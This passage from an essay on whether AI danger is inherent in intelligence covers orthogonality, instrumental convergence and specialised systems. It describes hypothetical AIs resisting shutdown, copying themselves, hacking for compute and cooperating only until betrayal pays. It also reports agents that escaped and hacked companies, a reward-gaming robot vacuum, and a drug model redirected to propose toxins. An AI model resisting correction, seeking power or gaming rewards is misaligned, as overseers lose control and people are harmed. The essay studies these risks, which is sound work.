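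A collection of safe services can also become unsafe when someone combines them. Drexler himself raised this possibility in 2015 as a reason to study the combined system as well as its parts. Suppose one service writes plans, another writes code and a third sends messages. A short program that passes each service's output to the next, and repeats the cycle, turns them into a system that acts in the world over long periods. Reviewing each service separately would miss this. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about a single model. Surrounding software can give it tools, memory and the opportunity to keep working with little supervision, so they treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment.

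In the 2019 report, Drexler says his model "brings ample risks". Services could make dangerous agents easier to build and empower people with bad intentions. He also says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the collection of services need further study. But he doubts that many people would have a good reason to build a general agent, since it would offer "no compelling value" over the services.

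Events have contradicted his last point. Companies have spent the past two years building and selling agents, and customers evidently find it convenient to hand over a whole job instead of arranging a dozen services. His related prediction, that competition would give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, is harder to judge, because letting an agent write software for hours without supervision is different from letting it decide what a company should do.

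### Microsoft's medical system

The best-known current version of the idea comes from Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team in November 2025 to work on what he calls humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes this as AI that tends to be domain-specific, has limited autonomy and always stays under human control.

Suleyman worries that a system with an open-ended ability to learn would keep improving, so people would have to contain and align it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer for how to do this. He proposes to avoid building such systems and concentrate on particular problems, where he expects "less severe alignment or containment challenges". In an article carried by LexisNexis, he went further and said specialist models could achieve superhuman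 performance with "virtually no existential risk whatsoever". His examples were AI that solves battery storage or develops new molecules.

His main example of progress is a medical system called MAI-DxO. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The human or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

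MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with probabilities. The second chooses the tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks for mistakes. After a debate, the panel agrees on what to do next.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, outperformed physicians on simulated cases in results published in *Science* in October 2026. It found the right diagnosis in 83% of difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47% (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). The physicians worked alone, although in practice the difficult cases would usually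 go to specialists or teams. Microsoft plans to test the system in a Boston hospital.

Most of MAI-DxO's skill comes from the general language model underneath, even though it looks like the kind of superhuman specialist Suleyman describes. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, scored 78.6% without MAI-DxO's panel of doctors. It was given little instruction beyond its role as a diagnostic assistant and how to order tests and ask questions. Adding the panel raised o3's score to as much as 85.5%. The panel could also reach 79.9% at an average cost of $2,397 per case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone. Nori and colleagues tried the panel with models from several other companies, and accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points.

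The 2026 results are similar. These are the scores on the difficult cases from Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian account of the study:

| Underlying model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

The panel helped most with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three models. Сизов notes that the gap between weaker and stronger models was still larger than the improvement from the panel. On the emergency cases, the panel barely changed the accuracy of GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

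MAI-DxO is a medical system in roughly the way a general-purpose computer running hospital software is a medical computer. The same underlying model can write code or draft a contract with different instructions. MAI-DxO is also an agent, by the usual definition, because it chooses questions and tests to reach a diagnosis.

None of this makes it dangerous. In the benchmark it can only ask questions, run tests and diagnose. It may get the diagnosis wrong, but it can't move money or break into a computer, whatever its underlying model has learned about those subjects. Suleyman is probably right that such a system carries little existential risk, but that is because its developers have restricted what it can do. The low risk is not evidence that the intelligence itself is narrow. It fits the fourth step of the argument, which places the danger in the connections.

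### A specialised use of a general system

Mathematics should be one of the best fields for specialised AI, because proving theorems requires no knowledge of people. Drexler listed superintelligent theorem provers first among his examples of systems that could be narrow yet powerful. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved the cycle double cover conjecture, is a general model whose abilities, though uneven, extended beyond mathematics.

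A superhuman theorem prover may not need to be general. Perhaps a narrow system could have found the same proof if somebody had spent as much money on building one. But success at one task is no longer good evidence that a system is narrow. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, anyone could safely conclude that it was good at chess and useless at everything else. Someone who hears today that an AI has proved a famous conjecture, or diagnosed patients better than a group of doctors, can't assume that it is bad at persuasion or hacking. "Specialised" now often describes how people are using a system that may be able to do much more.

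A limit on use is weaker than a limit on ability. Nobody can make Deep Blue hack computers by giving it new instructions, but the owner of a general model can quickly assign it a different task. Sienicki and Sienicki note that operators may expand a system's role over time, so its initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of later ones. Anyone who calls a medical AI safe because it is specialised therefore has to say whether the limit is on its use or its ability. If the limit is on use, they need to know what else the underlying model can do and who can remove the restrictions.

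Commercial incentives favour more general models. A company can spread the cost of training one over many products, and in the medical tests a better general model helped more than a better panel of doctors. Microsoft's own plans reflect these incentives. The first application that Suleyman describes is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people "learn, act, be productive and feel supported" and does not clearly belong to any one domain. He rejects the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the announcement as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in that race. Suleyman also concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this.

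Narrow products still sell. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the announcement of the October results, also advertises separate models for transcription, speech and images. People who only want a transcript have little reason to pay for a model that can do mathematics. The market seems to favour specialised models for simple, common tasks and general models for tasks that require judgement. Medicine requires judgement, so this pattern is a problem for Suleyman's plan.

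A better test may come from the model that Microsoft is building with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. According to Сизов, they plan to release it in 2027. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes it as a frontier model for healthcare. If its knowledge is mostly limited to medicine and it still outperforms general models, then superhuman specialists are a practical option in at least one difficult field. But a model that reads doctors' notes and talks to worried patients will need a lot of knowledge about ordinary life, as Drexler's translator does.

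### Dangerous specialists

Even a system that really is confined to one domain can be dangerous if that domain is dangerous. Sotos, who was worried about biology and chemistry, pointed out in 2021 that drug companies use software to predict which molecules will have harmful side effects, and that this software also contains the knowledge needed to cause those effects on purpose.

The following year, Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who work on drug discovery, reported that they had redirected one of their own models towards toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them.

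The result supports the premise that intelligence of this kind contains no ends. Nothing in the model favoured medicines over poisons, and it was as useful for designing one as the other. But the result also counts against the view that specialised systems are safe because they are specialised. The model couldn't hold a conversation or make a plan, but this didn't make it safe, because a person could supply the plan. The result also counts against Suleyman's choice of molecule-designing AI as an example of low risk, although he was talking about existential risk, and a new nerve agent is unlikely to kill everyone. A specialised biological AI that helped someone to start a pandemic would be harder to dismiss as an existential risk.

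Sotos concludes that savants deserve attention before superintelligence. He argues that they will arrive earlier, because a superintelligence has to be good at everything, including whatever the savants are good at. The harm would come from people using them, so this concern is specific to how the systems are built.

### Intelligence without power

Intelligence without resources or access is not power. Sotos observes that snakes, which have tiny brains, bite about 5 million people a year and kill 100,000. A superintelligence might need physical equipment that didn't exist yet, such as radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world. However clever its plan, it would have to wait for someone to build them, and people could use that time to stop it. Sotos recommends concentrating on the tools, because if dangerous equipment has good safeguards, it matters less who or what tries to misuse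 it.

He also tries to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add. Suppose that N people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. Civilisation gets through one year with probability (1 − P)^N, and through t years with probability (1 − P)^(Nt). Its median lifetime is the value of t that makes this one half:

t = ln(0.5) / (N · ln(1 − P))

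Sotos calls superintelligence unimportant because adding one to thousands of equally dangerous biologists barely shortens the median lifetime. With 3,000 molecular biologists and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the median is 231 years. A superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist would reduce it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and the superintelligence would reduce it by less than seven hours.

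The calculation is right, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumption that a superintelligence is about as dangerous as a biologist. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he says would be equivalent to about 50,000 biologists. Adding that many to the original 3,000 cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. He replies that far more than 3,000 people may already have the necessary skills, and he counts roughly 180,000 who published regularly on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them qualified, the median would be 3.8 years without any superintelligence, and adding one would reduce it only to about 3. But under those assumptions, civilisation would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of lasting from 2015 until now, so they probably overstate the risk. Nobody has measured N or P, and the importance of superintelligence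 depends on both.

The formula also treats a superintelligence as one more person with access to the same tools. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a less precise but more realistic model, in which a system's effective power depends on its cognitive capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination with others, surroundings and the controls on it. They don't specify the function because the effect of each factor depends on the rest. For example, better planning makes autonomous action more effective, and more autonomy lets a good planner do more. In a model like this, intelligence alone is not enough to make a system dangerous, but it can make every other factor more dangerous.

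A system may also be able to increase its own access. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it might have technical access beyond what anyone authorised, or influence a person who has the authority it lacks. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that OpenAI agents got loose in 2026, hacked other companies and ended up with access that nobody had meant to give them. Those agents were far from superintelligent. Intelligence is therefore distinct from power, and safeguards can help keep the two apart, but this separation is least dependable for the systems that are best at finding ways around obstacles. How hard such a system would try depends on its goals.

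## Whether a general intelligence could hold any goal

According to the orthogonality thesis, nobody can count on a highly intelligent machine to have decent goals. Some people disagree, because they think a mind clever enough to outwit humanity would also see that filling the world with paperclips is pointless. If they were right, a machine that was very good at getting around obstacles might still be harmless.

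Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its usual form: in principle, an agent could have more or less any final goal, whether it was stupid, brilliant or more or less anywhere in between. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. One of these agents might be a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

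The phrase "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that strongly wanted to be unintelligent and could modify itself would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom means instrumental intelligence, which he distinguishes from rationality. Some philosophers think that being rational includes wanting sensible things. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't mind any that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether Parfit was right, because the man could still be extremely good at planning to get what he wants, for example by scheduling his dental appointments on Tuesdays.

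Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who shares Bostrom's concern, gives a more everyday example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). A self-driving car can take any address as its destination, and making it a better driver won't cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

### Possible is not the same as likely

The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. It could be true whether 999 of a thousand superintelligences wanted to help people and the other wanted paperclips, or only one wanted to help and the rest wanted paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a suitably modest version, in which developers can't assume that a system has any particular goal, such as human welfare, however skilled it is at working out how to get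 what it wants.

The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Because statisticians often use "orthogonal" for uncorrelated variables, the name is easily misread as claiming that knowing how intelligent a system is would tell you nothing about its goals. Even if most conceivable goals are incompatible with human survival, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would almost certainly be hostile, as some people argue, because developers don't pick goals at random from all the conceivable ones.

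Bostrom also thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with humanlike values. This is a claim about which goals are likely, so it goes beyond the orthogonality thesis and needs its own evidence. It was more obvious in 2012 than it is today, because developers now train their models on an enormous amount of human writing.

A correlation between intelligence and good values would not contradict the thesis. In a summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Perhaps the scientists' intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. This is limited evidence, since many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their jobs, and two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard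 and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. Even a strong correlation among humans might not extend to machines, because humans start out with much the same needs and emotions, which machines may not share.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon object to how the orthogonality thesis fits into the standard argument. They think both premises of that argument are true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. The same fault spoils this argument: feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. Each premise is fine by itself, but "light" refers to weight in the first and color in the second.

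Müller and Cannon say that superintelligence, in the premise about losing control, is more of the general intelligence that humans have, which they take to include reflecting on goals. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is only instrumental. (Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, which defends the thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word.) The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing throughout, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn.

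The orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent system could hold any goal, is doubtful if "intelligence" means general intelligence. People reflect on their goals, especially when two of them conflict, and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand could reconsider. An intellect that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. To defend the thesis, someone would have to say that the machine could not reflect on its goals, that it could but wouldn't, that it would reflect but never revise them, or that it would revise them but fail to act on the changes. Müller and Cannon think all four claims conflict with the fact that humans do reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly.

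That fact is less decisive than they suggest. Humans revise their goals on ethical grounds, so we know that a general intelligence can do this, but not that every general intelligence would.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, the thesis holds, but Müller and Cannon doubt that humans would lose control. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but harmless, because it considers nothing beyond the board. A dangerous machine would have to consider more than the game, like Omohundro's chess computer, which works out that it needs electricity and its own survival to play well. Müller and Cannon call the limits of a problem its "frame" and regard the ability to step outside a frame as a mark of general intelligence. An adult does this when she lets a small child win at chess because she decides that having fun matters more than winning.

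Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, and the problem stays roughly "fight and stay alive". The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that calling both of them problem solvers misses what makes the general's job different.

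Müller and Cannon's last example is a vastly improved AlphaGo whose only goal is to win at Go. People who accept the standard argument expect this machine to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they never seem to expect it to think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it should keep its promises, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can work out so much about the world would stop short of questioning its own goal, and they write that the line between the two sets of thoughts "seems to be arbitrary."

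They conclude that no kind of intelligence is both general enough to escape human control and too narrow to reflect on ethics. They allow that there may be a continuum between general and narrow intelligence, and perhaps a technical "middle way", but do not explore it.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that is sufficiently good at achieving goals in the world would also be good at getting past people who try to stop it. He struggles to think of any part of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal. Even the ability to look beyond the frame of a task can serve one. A Go machine that considers its power supply has widened its search for ways to win, but its goal is still to win.

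The example of the general supports Häggström's view better than Müller and Cannon's. She may give up a hill, a battle or a whole province, but she judges each of these decisions by whether it helps to win the war. All her flexibility concerns instrumental goals. She would be questioning her final goal only if she asked whether the war was worth winning, and a general can be excellent at her job without ever asking that. Similarly, the adult who lets a child win at chess is serving a goal she had before the game began, the child's enjoyment. The examples show that a capable agent must be able to change its instrumental goals, but they don't show that it must be able to change its final goal.

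Häggström then goes through the four possibilities. By definition, a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. It would also act on whatever goals it ended up with, because he defines an AI's goal as what the AI acts to achieve. The remaining questions are whether it would reflect on its goals and whether it would revise them.

A superintelligence would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. Häggström is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goal. People seem to find such reflection useful and do it more than other animals, which might mean a superintelligence would do it even more. He calls this "extrapolating wildly" and says the answer may depend on how people design the machine.

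If the paperclip maker does consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard to compare the two, and its standard is still paperclips. It will therefore choose the goal that leads to more paperclips, which is almost always the one it already has. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps it. Dung makes the same point about football fans, who have good reason not to start supporting the other side if they want their team to win.

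There are exceptions, where an agent has reason to change its own goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the paperclip maker's code and gives it an ultimatum. If the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The paperclip maker calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Bostrom lists less dramatic cases, such as an agent that makes itself care about keeping promises so that others will trust it. In both examples the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the old one, not because of moral concern.

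The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its goal of making paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, but something closer to "make paperclips until something worthier turns up". This reply seems true only by definition, and he later conceded that it "has a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

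The assumption matters because people don't seem to have such goals. Häggström takes our search for the meaning of life as a sign that we don't know what our final goals are, if we have any. The closest human equivalent he can think of to the single-minded paperclip maker is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. An agent with several vague goals has no single standard for rejecting changes to them, so reflection could change its goals a great deal, for better or worse. Häggström's argument works for machines as single-minded as the addict, but it applies much less to machines whose goals are as vague as most people's. The definition of superintelligence doesn't determine which kind people would build.

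### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström answers the Go example by distinguishing two senses of "accessible", the word Müller and Cannon use for the thoughts the machine could have. A thought is accessible in the weak sense if the machine can consider whether it is true, and in the strong sense if the machine can come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider anything humans can, including the idea that it should keep its promises. But greater intelligence can make some thoughts less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

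Häggström argues that the Go machine could reject moral claims because it is intelligent. For example, if "utility" means winning at Go, it is false that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, so an intelligent machine would reject that claim.

This version of the reply is hasty, because a superintelligence would know that people who call bribery dishonourable don't mean that it loses games of Go. Häggström does better when he gives the moral words a fixed meaning. Suppose "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more suffering in the world. The machine can then agree that killing everyone has negative utility, and that bribery is dishonourable as humans use the word. But its only goal is to win at Go, so it has no reason to act differently.

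Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and still not care about doing what they recommend. Müller and Cannon anticipate this response and say that anyone who relies on it has to show that moral insight is possible without moral motivation, which depends on what moral insight would be.

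### If there are moral truths

Moral realism is the view that some things are wrong whatever anybody wants, just as 7 is prime whatever anybody wants. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. The AI would then follow the true values even where its designers wanted something else.

Häggström, who is sceptical of moral realism, points out that it would not be enough. A machine is bound to behave well only if three things are true:

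- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails. The paperclip maker would discover that its goal was wrong and give it up, even though this meant fewer paperclips.

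Häggström cannot rule this out, so he lets p be the probability that the Tall Order is true and r be the risk of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence if it is false. If the true morality favours human survival, the overall risk is (1 − p) × r. With made-up values of 25% for p and 20% for r, the risk falls from 20% to 15%. The possibility of moral truths that motivate everyone who learns them therefore lowers the estimated risk, but only certainty that such truths exist would reduce it to zero.

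The true morality might not favour human survival, either. Bostrom has considered that the right thing to do might be to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this would rearrange all available matter into whatever form feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is surely not human brains. He suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to create pleasure. Müller and Cannon say that if human extinction were ethically best, it would be odd to call it a "risk".

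Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that an AI's goal could be thought of as a point that moves as the AI reflects. If orthogonality holds, the point can come to rest almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order holds, it always ends up in the same place. Between these extremes, there could be a limited number of resting places, some good for humans and some terrible, and where a system ended up would depend on where it started. Builders would then have less choice of goals than orthogonality implies, but their choice of starting point would matter a great deal.

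Dung disputes the link between knowing what is right and being motivated to do it. Moral internalists think this link is necessary. In the strong version of their view, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If strong internalism were correct, a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would apparently have to be motivated to act well.

Both views have support among specialists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of those who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also accept only a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically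 rational, and a machine might be neither.

Dung grants strong internalism anyway but argues that it doesn't help. The standard challenge to internalism is the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well in theory but is completely unmoved by it, such as an ethics professor who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that this professor could exist but deny that the professor is sincerely making moral judgements. On their view, the professor only uses the words, or lacks the real concepts. Internalism is therefore a claim about when to call something a moral judgement, and can't be used to predict what an intelligent agent will do. If a superintelligence announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it had not meant what it said, which Dung calls "not comforting".

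The argument works against anyone who hopes to show from the meaning of "moral judgement" that a machine would behave well. A machine that made no sincere moral judgements would be just as dangerous if we declined to call it a superintelligence because it fell short of humans in that one domain. The same point applies to the Vatican's richer definition of intelligence. Bostrom likewise argues that an agent could be superb at planning even if it lacked whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths fully.

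Dung's reply doesn't completely answer a more practical version of the objection. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests that learning to respond to facts and to ethical considerations may depend on each other. He cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, it may be hard to remove a machine's sensitivity to ethics without also damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies that moral ability doesn't guarantee moral motivation, which is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis. But Railton's claim is about what usually develops together, and builders would care about a strong tendency even if it had exceptions.

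On the other side, Dung's evidence for orthogonality comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding some outcomes. They can choose almost any reward and get a system that is excellent at earning it. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because this scored points, so they were very capable at something meaningless, much as we would expect if orthogonality were true. As Dung says, it is an open question whether developers could choose rewards this freely and still produce the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence.

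### Mitchell and Russell

In a debate released in February 2021, Russell argued that the pursuit of true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time", and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it isn't. CHAI, the centre that Russell directs, announced the debate in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). The two had disagreed in print since 2019, when Russell imagined a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to do it by eliminating the human population.

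Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, replied that it is hard to take seriously a machine that is supposed to be far better than any human at everything, including general wisdom and social skills, yet doesn't realise that people who want a better climate also want to be alive. She argued that common sense, values and social judgement would restrain a generally intelligent machine, because general intelligence can't exist without them. She wrote that she couldn't prove the wider idea that the parts of intelligence are inseparable, but believed it.

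Mitchell made the same argument in the debate. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account, she said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell answered that powerful systems could pursue either good or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down what we mean by "good" as a single objective. The Computing Community Consortium's report of the debate says he compared this problem to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food and his family.

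The listener thought Russell was using "intelligence" to mean the power to steer the future towards many different goals, while Mitchell was using it to mean something closer to being helpful. If so, they should have debated whether a machine with Russell's kind of intelligence but not Mitchell's would be dangerous.

Being helpful takes both understanding what people want and caring about it. A toddler who gives the cat a bath may care about the cat without understanding what it wants. A con artist understands what his victim wants and uses this to rob her.

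Mitchell has a strong case about understanding, because a machine that could not work out what people meant by a request would be bad at predicting them and would struggle to outwit anybody. Language models are already fairly good at working out what people mean. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that the models' moral understanding makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded request. So the climate system is a poor example if its mistake is taking an instruction too literally, because more intelligence should make that mistake rarer.

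But Russell's argument doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected, much as Mitchell did, that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the machine may well be aware of them, but that they are "none of its concern" if its objective leaves them out.

Understanding what someone wants doesn't give a machine a reason to do it. Mitchell's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wanted it to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper on the back. The vacuum cleaner didn't understand what its owner wanted. If it had understood him perfectly but kept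 the same rewards, it would have known that he was annoyed, but driving backwards would still have earned the most reward.

Today's language models respond sensibly to loosely worded requests partly because they understand them and partly because developers have trained them to act on the likely meaning. The same understanding would help a model trained to deceive people. The models' understanding supports Mitchell's prediction about what capable systems would know, but how such systems use that knowledge depends on how they are built.

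Mitchell's deeper objection is that nobody could give a general intelligence a goal in the way Russell imagines. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she draws on research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and emotions, and argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a purely rational intelligence separate from them. She expects a machine's goals to develop through its social and cultural upbringing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from biology. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it from the start.

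The evidence for both views comes from humans and other animals, all of which evolved their intelligence. It shows that intelligence and values can develop together, but it is weaker evidence about systems that people build in a very different way. Even if Mitchell is right, that may not be reassuring. The human traits she describes include desires, a strong sense of self and a wish for autonomy, and plenty of people with all of these, along with common sense and a normal upbringing, have done terrible things. A machine that developed its own goals would also be harder to correct than one whose goals its builders could insert.

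So even on Mitchell's view, the danger depends on which goals the machine ends up with. The orthogonality thesis supports no stronger conclusion. Unless something like the Tall Order is true, there is no good argument that a superintelligence will be kind because it is intelligent. But the thesis is consistent with a kind superintelligence, so it can't show that intelligence is dangerous in itself. In terms of D(c, k), a system's goal is part of its construction k, and increasing its capability c doesn't determine the goal.

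The thesis also leaves open how probable a bad goal is. Someone who thinks bad goals are likely could try to show that developers' methods tend to produce them. Or they could argue that far more goals are dangerous than people realise, because a capable agent would take much the same harmful steps to pursue almost any goal.

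## Whether most goals lead a capable agent to seek power

Instrumental convergence is the strongest argument that the danger is inherent in intelligence, because it doesn't depend on a malicious goal. If agents with very different final goals would all try to survive and gather resources, we have reason to worry about a superintelligence even without knowing its goal. A machine with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of counting sand would both have reasons to stop people from interfering.

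### The chess machine

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Unlike chess programs such as Stockfish, it can plan for the world beyond the board. It can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. More computing power would let it search more moves, so it has a reason to break into other computers. It also has a reason to copy itself, because the copies could keep playing if the original stopped working. If someone reprogrammed it to play draughts, it would win fewer chess games, so it has a reason to prevent that.

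Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any advanced AI whose designers did not explicitly counteract them. Bostrom took up the idea but thinks the word is misleading, because it suggests an urge. People feel no urge to file tax returns, for example, but they file them because the trouble from not filing would interfere with most of the other things they want.

Bostrom lists five instrumental goals that he expects agents with many different final goals to share:

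- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can keep working on its goal.
- Keeping its final goal: a future self with a different goal would work on something else.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Better technology: it turns the same materials into more of whatever the agent wants.
- Resources: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

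He allows exceptions to most of these. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any single copy. Intelligence has drawbacks, and some agents can do without it. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

Even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking that there really are 32, using more resources each time. The benefit shrinks with each check, but the agent will continue as long as no other action serves its goal better.

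Such an agent need not be hostile from the start. Bostrom says that an agent calculating the digits of pi might cooperate with people while cooperation produced more digits, then turn on them once it expected to produce more without them. Its good behaviour while cooperation was useful would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

### Counting goals

A small example shows one way to express this mathematically. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then pick any of three others, A, B and C. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each outcome a value drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best for a quarter of goals and staying on is best for three quarters. If staying on leads to n outcomes instead of three, it is best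 for n/(n + 1) of goals, which is 99% when n is 99.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result. In their model the world is a finite set of states. The agent's actions move it from state to state, and each state gives it some reward. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They define the agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

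POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in, and R(s) is the reward for being there.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now.
- V*(s, γ) is the most reward that the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted in this way.
- E means the average over all the goals under consideration.
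- (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total so that it doesn't grow without limit for very patient agents.

The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent can't do anything about where it already is. Suppose that rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets whatever reward that state happens to give, so its power is 1/2. An agent about to choose among A, B and C, and stay there, gets the highest of three draws, which averages 3/4. (This matches the share of goals in the example only because the rewards are uniform.)

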